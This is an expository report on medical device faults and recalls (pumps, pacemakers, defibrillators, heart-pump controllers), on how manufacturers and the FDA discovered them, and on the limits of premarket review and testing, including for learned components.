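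A screen can also mislead because it malfunctions. In May 2024 Abbott warned hospitals about the HeartMate System Monitor, an older unit than the Touch tablet. Its screen could freeze, show overlapping buttons or display wrong information, which could lead a clinician to stop the pump by accident. The FDA's *Left Ventricular Assist System (LVAS) Monitor Correction* lists 14 injuries and no deaths. MedTech Dive reported 13 complaints of accidental stops. In those cases the pump restarted automatically and, according to Abbott, the patients had no symptoms. Another 22 complaints were about operations that ran longer because staff had to restart or replace the monitor.

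The FDA advised restarting any monitor that had been running for a long time. This suggests that something built up in the unit with use, as in Wallace and Kuhn's example of a program that failed under heavy use. With both HeartMate and SynchroMed, a clinician gave a harmful command because of a screen. But the SynchroMed screen displayed what its designers intended, so checking the code against the design would not have found the problem.

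False warnings can do harm in the same way. In 2020 LivaNova recalled the Model 3000 programmer again because it could display a false warning after a doctor raised the current from zero and reread the implant's settings. The doctor might conclude that the implant was broken and operate, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1563-2020*.

An algorithm on SynchroMed's software card also sometimes displayed the wrong date for replacing the pump. Medtronic confirmed nine such cases in 2012, when more than 140,000 of the pumps were in patients worldwide. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic, Model 8870, Application Software Card* (2012), a pump could reach the end of its life before anyone replaced it, and the patient's symptoms would return. Medtronic corrected the fault with a new card and knew of no serious harm to patients.

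A third problem concerned the priming bolus, a quick push of drug that fills the pump's tubing. In 2013 Medtronic warned that patients could receive drug unintentionally during the procedure, and in 2016 it changed both the software card and the labelling, according to Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic updates troubled SynchroMed infusion pump in class 1 recall*. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017) relayed the warning that the resulting overdose or underdose could lead to coma or death. The change to the labelling as well as the software suggests a badly specified procedure rather than a coding error.

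### A setting that nobody noticed

Some faults lie in a setting that no clinician sees. Philips sells a heart-monitoring service for patients who wear a skin patch. The patch is not an implant, but the service works much like remote monitoring of one. Software sorts the recordings, and technicians review the suspicious ones and alert the doctor. From July 2022 to July 2024, one step in the analysis was switched off, so some recordings never reached a technician. These included dangerous fast rhythms that the algorithm had already identified, according to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*.

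Doctors could therefore receive a report with episodes missing and have no reason to doubt it. The FDA knows of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem. Its database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), lists a quantity of about 130,000 but only one copy of the software, so a single wrong setting was enough to affect the entire quantity.

Philips called this a software configuration issue, while the FDA recorded the cause as "use error". Fierce Biotech noted in *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* that the correction needed no software update, which suggests that the code itself was sound. The doctors who relied on the reports had not misused anything, so whoever configured the service presumably made the error. The requirements were arguably also at fault, since a routine comparison of recordings received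 with recordings reviewed might have exposed the gap within days.

### Causes in the FDA's records

The FDA's cause labels do not separate these faults reliably. The agency filed the stimulator programmer's miscalculation under "device design" and SynchroMed's wrong replacement date under "software design", although both look like calculation errors. Some of the heart device recalls listed under device design in Chen's count may therefore have been due to software faults.

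Other recalls come with too little information to classify the fault. In November 2026 Tandem Diabetes recalled certain Mobi insulin pumps, which are worn outside the body, because they could sound a false blockage alarm and stop delivering insulin until the user responded. The company had reported 1,248 serious injuries by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). A bad sensor or a coding error could cause this. Tandem is removing only some of the pumps and sending new instructions to owners of the rest, which suggests a defect in particular units rather than in software that every pump shares. But a fault in the specification, such as an alarm threshold too strict for the ordinary variation between pumps, would produce the same pattern.

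## How the faults came to light

When an implant malfunctions, its manufacturer is usually the first to hear of it outside the clinic. A patient faints or a routine check turns up an odd reading, and a doctor or company representative calls the manufacturer. Outsiders rarely learn how the company handles these complaints. Guidant, a large defibrillator maker, is an exception. After heavy criticism in 2005 over defects it had not disclosed, it gave an independent panel access to its documents and staff. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) describes how the company handled complaints.

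### Complaints and the maker's own tests

Guidant's field technicians seem to have been the largest source of reports. A technical services group, staffed by engineers and a few nurses but no physicians, reviewed each complaint and passed anything that looked like a malfunction to a product performance engineer. Meanwhile, the company decided whether it had to report the event to the FDA.

The engineer had to declare a "trend" once four similar events occurred within 12 months. This declaration started a risk assessment, which graded the problem by how often it happened and how badly it could hurt someone. Any problem that could kill went into the highest risk zone, however rare.

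A system like this can catch a common fault within months, but it is worse at catching rare ones. If a fault makes one device in 10,000 fail each year, there will be about two failures a year among 20,000 patients, and the count will seldom reach four. Engineers could open a trend after a single event if they saw a danger, so the system relied heavily on their judgement and time. At times Guidant had filled only one of its three posts for reviewing defibrillator problems. Summaries of all the trends went to many employees, including senior managers. The panel thought this may have reassured people, because many colleagues had read the same summaries and none had raised a concern.

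Makers can also run tests instead of waiting for complaints. *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, New York Times, 2005) reported that Guidant had tested its Contak Renewal defibrillators, some of which had short-circuited. The tests suggested that the failure rate, then 0.09%, might rise over time to between 0.2% and 0.6%. Complaints cannot provide such a forecast. But Guidant already knew about the short circuits, and engineers can test only for failures they have thought of.

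A maker may also find a fault before understanding it. In June 2005 Guidant recalled 21,000 other defibrillators over a programming error. The program could get stuck in a loop while performing a certain function. Guidant advised doctors to change the settings until it had a permanent fix, but according to Myerburg and colleagues, one of the suggested changes could make the problem worse. Guidant had to issue a second recall to correct its advice. The first recall was Class II and the second was Class I.

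### Taking returned devices apart

A complaint describes what happened to the patient, but engineers often have to open the device to find out why. In July 2005 Guidant warned doctors about nine older pacemaker models made between 1997 and 2000. Some pacemakers had stopped working, and two may have kept pacing at a high rate. These failures looked unrelated until engineers traced them to a seal that degraded over the years and let moisture in. In a database sorted by symptom, the same fault could have ended up under several different codes.

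Meier (2005) reports in *Pacemakers by Guidant Have Flaw* that Guidant had identified 69 devices that might have the problem, out of about 78,000 with the same seal. The warning came nearly five to nearly eight years after the company made the devices, partly because the moisture took so long to build up.

This kind of analysis depends on getting the device back. One patient whose pacemaker may have run too fast died, but nobody returned the pacemaker, so Guidant could not tell whether the device or the patient's illness caused the death. The panel found that no company in the industry had a system to ensure that devices were returned after they were removed or the patient died.

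Software faults are hard to find because they leave no visible damage, unlike a cracked seal, which an engineer can see under a microscope. The engineer has to recreate the events that set off the failure, using whatever record the device stored. If the record is missing, the device may pass every test.

### The physicians who asked about Guidant's defibrillator

In the best-known case of late disclosure, Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR defibrillator could short-circuit while charging to deliver a shock, which left it unable to treat the patient. The fault was electrical rather than in the software, but the case shows the delay between a maker discovering a fault and the public learning of it.

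Guidant noticed the flaw in 2002. It changed production in April, found that it needed a second change, and introduced a revised device in November. It did not retrieve the older stock, and doctors went on to implant about 4,000 uncorrected devices. Guidant had shipped about 1,300 of these from its own inventory, and the rest were already with sales staff or in hospitals.

Guidant did not tell doctors or patients about the short circuits. Its policy was to notify them when a device failed more often than predicted or when it had new advice that could improve patients' outcomes, and it concluded that the short circuits met neither condition. It also judged that surgery to replace the devices would be riskier than leaving them in. In June 2005 the Prizm 2 DR's overall failure rate was better than the company's goal of 0.032% a month, but a device can have a very low overall failure rate and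 still have a rare fault that kills patients.

In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a genetic heart disease, died while mountain biking. His doctors, including a cardiologist whom American Medical News (2005) names as Barry Maron, learned from Guidant that his model of implanted device had a history of electrical failures, and they urged the company to warn other physicians. Meier reports that company officials said they did not plan to, because they did not consider the problem significant. According to the New England Journal of Medicine blog post *What Are the Lessons of the Riata ICD Lead Recall?* (2012), Robert Hauser of the Minneapolis Heart Institute first drew attention to the failures. In late May, as the New York Times was publishing an article, Guidant disclosed 25 other events in a letter to doctors. The recall followed in June.

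The public warning came about ten weeks after the death gave physicians a reason to ask questions. The maker had known about the fault for three years. The 26 known short circuits among an estimated 24,000 patients amount to about one in 900, so most doctors who implanted the device would never have seen one. A doctor who did see one could not have known about the others without asking the company.

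Physicians can sometimes recognise a problem from the type of failure before the failure rate looks unusual. Doctors implanted more than 268,000 of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads for implanted defibrillators. By March 2007 reports of failures were no more frequent than for other leads, but the failures were near the far end of the wire, where leads do not normally fail. Medtronic recalled the lead on 15 October 2007, according to NEJM Clinician.

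### What the FDA knew about Guidant

The panel wrote that Guidant had reported its defects to the FDA as the rules required, but the panel had relied on Guidant for documents and had not checked that they were complete. In 2010 Guidant pleaded guilty to making a false statement in a required submission about the Prizm 2 DR and to failing to notify the FDA of a correction to the Renewal. The plea agreement called for a penalty of more than $296 million, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

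According to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, Guidant falsely told the FDA in August 2003 that its design changes did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness, when it had made them to correct the short circuit. A regulator that relies on the manufacturer's explanation can miss a fault even when it has the relevant filing.

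The FDA was also slow to share the information it had. Manufacturers sent the agency annual reports on each heart device with far more detail about performance than they routinely gave doctors, and the agency kept these reports confidential.

The FDA worked faster once the Prizm 2 DR case was public. Its staff asked whether Guidant's other products had the same design problem, which led them to the Renewal. Guidant already had 14 reports of electrical failures in older Renewal devices, and a report of a patient's death arrived on 30 May. The FDA already knew that Guidant had changed how it made the Renewal, but learned the scale of the problem only during its review.

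### Infusion pumps and pooled reports

A regulator that pools reports is better placed than any single maker or hospital to see the same weakness in several companies' products. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) covers infusion pumps that stay outside the body. From 2005 to 2009, the agency received about 56,000 adverse event reports on them, and makers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in Class I. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010).

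American hospitals and other care facilities had more than two million such pumps in 2006. If all the reports had come from those facilities, a facility with 500 pumps would have filed about three a year, probably about different models and problems, so its staff would have had little chance of noticing a pattern.

One fault the FDA describes is "key bounce". When someone presses a key, the metal contacts underneath can touch, spring apart and touch again within a few thousandths of a second. Software normally ignores a second contact that comes too soon to be another press. If it does not, one press counts as two. In the FDA's example, a pump occasionally recorded a single zero as a double zero, so a nurse's entry of 10 could register as 100, a tenfold overdose.

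A hospital could hardly tell this pump fault from a typing mistake after a single incident. The wrong number is on the screen, the nurse was the last person to touch the keypad, and the next hundred entries may work perfectly. If several hospitals report similar incidents with the same pump, a nurse's mistake is a much less likely cause. The FDA concluded from its pooled reports that many problems came from design and engineering, which could cause failures directly or lead users into errors.

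The agency took years to address pump failures as a wider problem. It acknowledged that it had mostly dealt with them case by case, and that the same problems kept occurring. In April 2010 it started an initiative covering all makers of external pumps, the first time it had acted against a whole class of devices. American Medical News (2010) reported that Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the agency's device centre, said there had been problems with every kind of infusion pump on the market.

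Pooling also requires somebody to gather the reports, and it still misses events that nobody reports. In Europe, manufacturers' safety notices are spread across separate national websites, so Ren and colleagues had to write software to collect them for their study of pacemakers and defibrillators, which few clinics could do.

### A pacemaker recall after 19 months

Even when reports reach the database, a recall may take a long time. In *Outcomes Before and After the Recall of a Heart Failure Pacemaker*, Sengupta, Storey and colleagues (2020) followed patients with Medtronic's InSync III, a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's chambers in people with heart failure. Its battery's internal resistance could rise until pacing stopped without warning. This was again a hardware fault, similar to the later battery problem in Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers.

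Doctors at the Minneapolis Heart Institute implanted the InSync III in 448 patients between 2003 and 2011, and were still actively following 90 of them in 2015. The first failure in this group came that May. By the recall in November, five of the 90 had fainted because their pacemakers had stopped pacing.

The FDA's database received 23 reports of the battery problem before the recall, the first in April 2014, 19 months earlier. Reports of a second fault, a bad wire connection, went back to January 2009. The recall notice did not mention the wire or warn doctors that checking the pacemaker with a programmer could stop it from pacing. Carroll, writing for Reuters Health, reported that 205 devices had gone back to the maker by January 2019. The battery had failed in 158 of them, including eight during programming or data transmission, and the wire had failed in 35.

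Sengupta and colleagues concluded that the recall was late and incomplete, and that the FDA should have put it in Class I instead of Class II. The American College of Cardiology's *Outcomes Before and After Recall of a Heart Failure Pacemaker* (2019) summarizes the study and objects that the 23 battery failures amounted to only 0.02% of the more than 96,800 pacemakers implanted, and that a premature Class I recall might have sent thousands of patients into risky operations. Charles Love, a device specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Carroll that makers also need time to work out whether a returned device has a random component failure or a fault that others share.

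The worry about unnecessary surgery is well founded. In February 2005 Medtronic told doctors that the battery in one defibrillator model could drain too fast, and estimated that this would affect 0.2% to 1.5% of units. By June doctors had replaced the device in about 15% of the 87,000 patients, according to Meier.

The 0.02% figure is less convincing. Only about 22,000 of the pacemakers were still active when they were recalled, and 23 failures among those is 0.1%. If patients everywhere had fainted at the Minneapolis rate, there would have been more than 1,200 cases. The clinic's five cases include wire failures, and its pacemakers may have been older than average, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The database had probably recorded only a small share of the failures. Medtronic could also have warned doctors about the signs of failure without recommending surgery, although some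 patients would surely have asked for it anyway.

### Registries and remote monitoring

A registry, which follows every patient in a defined group, depends less on voluntary reports and also records how many devices are in use. In a small example from Iceland, researchers followed 52 patients with the Riata, a defibrillator lead that St. Jude Medical had recalled, and 50 with other defibrillators. Over eight years, leads failed unexpectedly at a rate of 4.41 per 100 patient-years in the recall group and 1.13 in the other, according to Healio's *Reports question adequacy of cardiac device safety surveillance system* (2019).

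Such a study can measure a known fault well but would be slow to discover a rare one, because a failure that affects one patient in 900 would probably not occur among 52 patients. Myerburg and colleagues proposed following a larger sample of patients completely, through several big practices or insurance records. Such follow-up would also show how many events ordinary reports miss.

Remote monitoring could supply much of the data. The first system for heart implants gained US approval in 2000, and monitoring later became standard care, according to *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices*. But what the implants transmit, and how often, varies by maker. One company's implants send data every day, while others follow different schedules. The Heart Rhythm Society's *2024 HRS perspective on advancing workflows for CIED remote monitoring* notes that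 malfunctions in heart implants are still detected mainly through voluntary reports, and argues that pooling detailed data would reveal bad components earlier.

A US programme for military veterans shows that central review is possible. Its staff review every transmission for 122 clinics and identify patients affected by recalls, according to Dhruva, Marunick and colleagues (2025), in *Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program*.

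Monitoring does not catch every fault. Medical Xpress (2021) describes two patients whose batteries failed early in recalled St. Jude Assurity and Endurity pacemakers. After the recall, the maker at first recommended standard monitoring, in which patients send data every three months and the pacemaker transmits alerts for certain problems. But a battery can fail between scheduled transmissions, and a pacemaker without power cannot send an alert.

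Software faults can also go unnoticed because the monitoring data come from the device itself. If its program counts muscle noise as heartbeats, the heart rate it transmits will be wrong. A clinician can discover the mistake only if the device also sends the underlying signal and somebody looks at it.

In the United States, news of a recall can take weeks to reach hospitals and months to reach patients, according to Healthcare Dive. The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* sets a 24-hour target for manufacturers to notify hospitals or patients, and manufacturers in Japan must obtain signed confirmation that the notice arrived.

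### Outside researchers

Independent researchers can look for faults that have not yet hurt anyone. In the 2008 experiment, as Sandler and colleagues recount, Fu's group partly worked out the radio protocol of a 2003 model of defibrillator. They could read the patient's medical data, drain the battery by keeping the device awake, switch off its therapy and make it deliver shocks. Complaint files would not have revealed this weakness, because nobody had documented an attack on a patient.

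The method is slow and narrow. The device model was about five years old at the time of the study, and the researchers examined one product at a time without access to its source code. Researchers investigating a device's radio could easily miss an obscure timing error in how the device classifies heartbeats.

Other outsiders work from public records. Cardiologists at the Minneapolis Heart Institute Foundation searched adverse event reports from 1997 to 2003 and found at least 212 deaths from failures in five brands of defibrillator. The 2006 study of confirmed malfunctions counted only 31 deaths over a longer period, largely because it required much stricter proof.

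### Abiomed's pump controllers

Abiomed's Impella is a temporary heart pump on a catheter, which staff run from a bedside console called the Automated Impella Controller. In 2026 the FDA described a software fault in which an internal error can force the controller to restart under an unusual combination of conditions. The patient's heart must have produced almost no pulse for more than 80 minutes, and the pressure in its main pumping chamber must then change suddenly while the controller is calculating that pressure. Turning off the pressure display does not prevent this. The screen goes black during the restart, with no further alert.

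This was one of many problems with the same console. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA shares another warning about Impella heart pumps after death* counts six controller recalls between July 2025 and May 2026. The causes varied. In August 2025 Abiomed asked hospitals to stop using certain controllers because of a hardware fault, capacitors with too low a voltage rating. In February 2026 it warned that the alarm for a blocked purge system could come late with one type of pump, a delay the FDA attributed to software design. On 23 September 2026, Newsroom America reported another FDA alert about the quality of the controllers' hardware, firmware and software.

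The September notice was an "early alert", which the FDA publishes while it is still reviewing a potentially serious problem. Abiomed notified customers on 23 June 2025 that the controller might fail to detect a pump and show no visual alarm, a problem linked to three deaths. The FDA's news release followed eight days later, on 1 July, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags blood pump controller issue linked to 3 deaths*. But early alerts don't shorten the delay before a maker discloses a fault, which lasted years in the Guidant case.

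### What made the failures noticeable

Device failures tended to come to light through something people could see, such as a fainting patient or a pump set to ten times the dose. Impella patients are in hospital, so nearby staff notice a black screen at once. But Philips' heart-monitoring service had no such visible sign, and some recordings went unreviewed for two years. A nerve stimulator that delivers too little current is almost as hard to notice, because a patient with epilepsy may have seizures even when the implant works. A learned component could miss a dangerous heart rhythm with just as little visible sign.

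Investigators must also be able to tell which device failed and which others might share the fault. Guidant could separate its older defibrillators from the corrected ones by date of manufacture. FDA's *Early Alert* about the wrong capacitors links to a list of the affected serial numbers. A serial number is not enough to trace a software fault, because an update can change a device's program without changing its serial number. A report that leaves out the software version may therefore describe a failure accurately but not show who else is at risk.

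Even a visible failure in a well-identified device is not investigated if nobody suspects the device. Oukrop was 21 and had an implant meant to prevent this kind of death, so the doctors asked questions. All 90 patients in the Minneapolis study had pacemakers designed for heart failure, and half were over 71 when they received them. Doctors may blame such a patient's sudden death on the disease, as DiMarco noted, and then the pacemaker may never go back to the manufacturer.

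## What review before sale could and could not have caught

Many of these faults surfaced only after a patient collapsed or a clinician noticed something odd. The maker and the FDA each had an earlier chance to find them. Before a device goes on sale, its maker tests the software, and an FDA reviewer then reads what the maker has written about the design and the tests.

### What a reviewer receives

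In June 2023 the FDA replaced its 2005 advice on what makers should submit about software. It now asks for one of two levels of documentation. The Enhanced level applies where a software failure would carry a probable risk of death or serious injury, before counting any safeguards. The Basic level covers everything else. A forehead thermometer needs Basic documentation and a hospital ventilator needs Enhanced, as do most Class III devices, including pacemakers. Three FDA officials, Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras (2023), in *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance*, listed the documents for makers:

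| Document | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software description, requirements and architecture diagrams | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management file | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design specification | Maker keeps it on file | Yes |
| Tests of the whole system | Full protocol and report | Full protocol and report |
| Tests of single units and of units working together | Summary | Full protocols and reports |
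| Development and maintenance practices | Declaration that the maker follows a recognised standard, or a summary | The same declaration, or a summary and a full maintenance plan |
| History of tested versions | Yes | Yes |
| Known bugs the maker has not fixed | Yes, with reasons | Yes, with reasons |

The risk management file matters most for safety. In it, the maker lists every hazard it knows of or can foresee, rates each one, describes the safeguard and rates the risk that remains. A reviewer can pick a safeguard and trace it through the other documents. If the file for a drug pump sets a maximum dose as a safeguard, the requirements should include that limit, and the test report should show that somebody tried to exceed it. The version history shows whether the software the maker tested is the software it intends to sell.

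The FDA does not routinely review a device's source code. "We're looking at documentation. We're not looking at source code," FDA policy analyst Justin Post said, according to the webinar transcript, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023). He added that reviewers can ask for more if the documents reveal problems. The agency has sometimes gone further. In 2010, Sandler and colleagues note, it gave infusion pump makers the option of having its experts analyse their code before review.

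The FDA also lets the maker choose its development and testing methods. Separate quality rules require the maker to validate the software by showing that it meets users' needs and does its intended job. These rules have covered new device software since June 1997, according to the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Since February 2026 they have followed an international standard, ISO 13485.

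A careful reader of such documents could have caught some of the faults described earlier. The risk file should cover foreseeable misuse, and hospital staff unplugging a cable too early is easy to foresee. A reviewer who found no entry for it in the HeartMate Touch file could have asked what happened to unfinished commands. Makers may also include screen mock-ups in the requirements, so a reviewer might have noticed the ambiguous hour and minute fields on the SynchroMed programmer.

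The fault in LivaNova's programmer, which could set a nerve stimulator to the wrong current, would have been much harder to catch in a review before sale. The requirement was presumably correct, and if the maker's tests missed the values that went wrong, the reviewer would have seen a report in which every test passed.

### Testing every pair of settings

Wallace and Kuhn counted how many conditions had to coincide before each device failed, using the 109 recalls that were described in enough detail. From these counts they worked out how much testing would have been needed to find the faults.

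A single condition was often enough to cause a failure. One monitor let users set its carbon dioxide alarm above the permitted maximum without any warning, so a tester who entered one excessive value would have found the fault. Other failures required two conditions. A ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three of the 109 failures required more than two. The most complicated was a pump error that could occur when the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time and the battery was charged.

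Wallace and Kuhn concluded that testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 98% of the 109 problems, though their counts give 106, or 97%.

Wallace and Kuhn use an example to show that testing every pair of settings is practical. A device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible settings, has 10^20 combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years. But the 20 inputs form only 190 pairs, each with 100 combinations of settings, so there are 19,000 pairs of settings to cover. Each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 pairs of settings. They cite a method that covers all 19,000 in 180 tests.

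By the same reasoning, covering every combination of three settings takes at least 1,000 tests, and covering every combination of four takes at least 10,000. The pump with the 31-day fault would have required testing every combination of four.

The 97% applies only to the recalls that Wallace and Kuhn could judge. Another 233 recalls had too little detail. These may well have involved more complex triggers, since a fault with a simple trigger is easier to understand and describe. If pairwise testing would have found none of those 233 faults, it would have caught the faults behind 31% of all the recalls. Sandler and colleagues wrongly extend the 98% reported in Wallace and Kuhn's paper to all the failures in the study.

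Testers also have to think of a condition before they can include it. One device showed the wrong kind of warning when used with old electrodes. A single test could find this fault, but only if someone had listed electrode age as an input. Abiomed's heart pump console had a restart fault that required 80 minutes with almost no pulse, a condition that no list of the console's settings would have included.

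Finally, the tester has to know how the device should behave. A tester who restarted an Accolade pacemaker three times within 48 hours would have recorded a pass, because it would have entered Safety Mode as its designers intended.

Wallace and Kuhn could not tell which methods the makers had used, so some of the faults may have survived thorough testing. Still, their examples strongly suggest that many makers skipped easy tests. A reviewer with the full test protocols could look for such gaps, but the FDA's list of documents does not require makers to test every pair of settings.

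### A component that reads a raw signal

Pairwise testing suits a device with a short list of settings, but a learned component that reads a heart signal has no such list. If a neural network classifies ten seconds of signal, measured 250 times a second, it has 2,500 inputs. If each input can take one of 4,096 values, the number of possible signals has about 9,000 digits.

Covering every pair of values would take at least 17 million tests. A computer could run that many, but the results would mean very little, because a heart rhythm is a pattern across hundreds of measurements and no two of them are enough to identify it. A signal built to cover as many pairs as possible would look like static, and no cardiologist could say how the network should classify it.

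Testing pairs of settings works for ordinary code because programmers tend to write rules that depend on only one or two conditions. If the rule for a large dose in body-weight mode is wrong, it will usually be wrong whatever the other settings are. A neural network can combine all 2,500 measurements to reach each answer, so there is no reason to expect its mistakes to depend on just two.

Like a neural network, a conventional defibrillator reads a raw heart signal, but its software soon reduces the signal to a few numbers, such as the gap between beats. If the limit for that gap is 320 milliseconds, a tester can try 319, 320 and 321. A network also has a boundary between the signals it classifies as dangerous and the rest, but nobody wrote that boundary down, so the tester does not know where to look. The contrast is weaker at the first step, when a conventional device has to distinguish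 a heartbeat from muscle noise, because testing that step requires realistic signals as well as a list of settings.

Developers therefore test a learned component largely by sampling. They run it on recordings for which experts have already agreed on the right answer and count the mistakes. How much a good result proves depends on the number of recordings and where they came from.

### How many patients it takes to find a rare failure

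A maker seeking 510(k) clearance does not have to run a prospective study in people, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Premarket approval is stricter, but the trials behind it have often been weak. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier research, cites an analysis of 123 studies that supported approvals of heart and blood vessel devices between 2000 and 2007. Researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments in only 27% of the studies, though random assignment is not always possible with a device. Of the main outcomes, 88% were surrogates, which are indirect measures of benefit used in place of final outcomes such as death. A device can do well on a surrogate while a rare fault goes unnoticed.

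Outsiders cannot always check the evidence from premarket studies. Between 20% and 51% of the premarket approval studies for high-risk heart devices remained unpublished, according to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*.

Even a well-designed trial will miss rare failures if it is too small. Suppose 300 patients receive an implant and none has a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, each patient would have a 99% chance of avoiding a failure, and the chance that all 300 would avoid one would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual standard, which accepts a 5% risk of error, the trial rules out failure rates above 1% but not lower ones.

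A trial of *n* patients with no failures rules out failure rates above about 3/*n*, so ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients. If one patient does have a failure, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

The short circuit in Guidant's Prizm 2 DR defibrillator is known to have affected about one device in 900. At that rate, a trial of 300 patients would have had roughly a 72% chance of including no cases, even if it had continued long enough for every failure to occur.

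Trials before sale are usually too short to reveal failures that are rare or slow to develop. The main studies behind recent high-risk devices followed patients for a median of six to nine months, according to Craven. If a trial followed 300 patients for nine months, or 225 patient-years, and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be up to about 1.3% a year, at 95% confidence. If that rate stayed constant, about 12% of patients would have a failure within ten years. A fault that takes years to develop, like the leaking seal in Guidant's older pacemakers, would probably not appear in such a trial.

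Engineers can make up some of the difference with bench tests. A hundred pacemakers connected to simulated hearts for 30 days would handle about 300 million beats. If nothing went wrong, the same rule would exclude any fault that occurs more often than once in 100 million beats, but only for the kinds of heartbeat the simulator produces. A real patient may have others.

Learned components have an advantage here because a developer can test one on stored recordings from 30,000 people without operating on anybody. The recordings have to come from that many different people, since a hundred recordings from each of 300 patients would provide 30,000 tests but cover only 300 hearts. The patients also have to resemble those who will use the device, and the expert labels have to be more accurate than the component. If cardiologists mislabel one recording in 1,000, a developer cannot use their labels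 to confirm an error rate of one in 10,000.

The numbers are even harder to reach for missed emergencies. To show that a component misses fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous rhythms, the developer needs about 30,000 recordings of dangerous rhythms. Recordings of healthy hearts do not count toward that total because they contain no dangerous rhythms to miss. Stored recordings also cannot show whether the device helps patients, and trials that might show this are scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices.

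### High-risk devices approved from 2014 to 2023

If trials are too small and short to reveal many faults, serious recalls should be common even among devices that went through the strictest review. A study by Mooghali and colleagues, published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2026, supports this. It covered 193 high-risk devices that won premarket approval between January 2014 and December 2023, nearly three quarters of them implantable, and counted recalls up to July 2025. More than a third of the devices had a serious recall, and 20 (10.4%) had at least one Class I recall. Craven, who gives the study's detailed results, reports that the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, several times longer than the typical trial.

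The researchers attributed 71.7% of the recalls to causes that arose before sale and 10.6% to causes that arose afterwards. Design or selection problems were the most common reason, at 37.2%. Although most of the problems existed before sale, a reviewer could not necessarily have recognised them from the documents.

The researchers also looked for characteristics that might have identified the troublesome devices in advance, and most of those they examined made no significant difference. These were the exceptions:

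| Characteristic | Type of recall | Share of devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Supports or sustains life | Serious | 46.7%, against 30.1% of other devices |
| Supports or sustains life | Class I | 23.3%, against 4.5% |
| Cardiovascular | Class I | 16.2%, against 4.3% |
| FDA required a study after approval | Serious | 40.0%, against 22.6% |
| Main trial had no control group | Class I | 33.3%, against 6.3% where a control group was treated at the same time |

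The higher Class I rate for life-supporting devices is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not very informative because the FDA ranks recalls by hazard. The same fault is more likely to count as Class I in a pacemaker than in a device the patient can do without. The FDA may require a study after approval because it already has doubts about a device, in which case reviewers had some sense of the risk. Alternatively, the extra study may uncover more faults.

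The result for control groups is more interesting because a maker can choose a better trial design. Weak trials may have let worse devices through. But makers may also use uncontrolled trials when a patient group is small or a fair comparison is difficult, and those devices could be riskier however they are tested. With so many characteristics compared, one or two of the weaker differences could have arisen by chance.

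None of these characteristics would work well for screening devices. More than half of the life-supporting devices had no serious recall, and nearly a third of the other devices did.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of those with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This does not show that premarket approval, the stricter review, is useless or harmful, because the FDA reserves it mainly for devices that are dangerous to begin with. Devices with 510(k) clearance still made up 97% of those recalled, because there are so many more of them. They accounted for 71.3% of the heart and blood vessel devices in Class I recalls from 2013 to 2022, according to Healio (2024).

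Recall figures also include only devices that reached the market, so they can show how much review missed but not how much it caught. If a reviewer's question led a maker to correct a pump's dose limit before approval, none of these studies would count the patients that correction saved.

### The proposal to publish source code

FDA reviewers do not normally read an implant's source code. Sandler and colleagues wanted the agency to require makers of life-critical implants to publish theirs so that outsiders could read it. At the very least, they argued, the FDA should keep a copy of the software in every implant in use, in case a maker goes bankrupt.

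They started from an estimate that an experienced engineer makes about one error in every 100 lines of code. At that rate, a million-line program would begin with about 10,000 errors, and about 1,000 would remain after the maker corrected 90% of them. They reasoned that if more people read the code, they would find more of the remaining errors.

The evidence they cite is less direct. The security firm Veracode examined 1,591 programs and found that open-source teams fixed security weaknesses in an average of 36 days, compared with 82 for commercial software. But the open-source programs had almost as many weaknesses when first submitted. This suggests that public code gets repaired faster but is not much safer when released. The programs were also not implant software. A pacemaker's code would probably attract far fewer readers than a popular operating system's, and those readers would need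 to understand cardiology as well as programming.

Sandler and colleagues answer the objection that publishing the code would help attackers by arguing that secrecy offers little protection. Fu's 2008 experiment supports this argument, because the researchers took control of a defibrillator without seeing its code.

Karen Sandler, the paper's lead author, received a Medtronic defibrillator in 2008 and wanted to see its code. According to MassDevice's *Medical device security*, Sandler contacted three major manufacturers, offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and filed a freedom of information request, all without success. Medtronic replied that its software was highly specialised for its own custom hardware, so a patient was unlikely to "see value in viewing" it.

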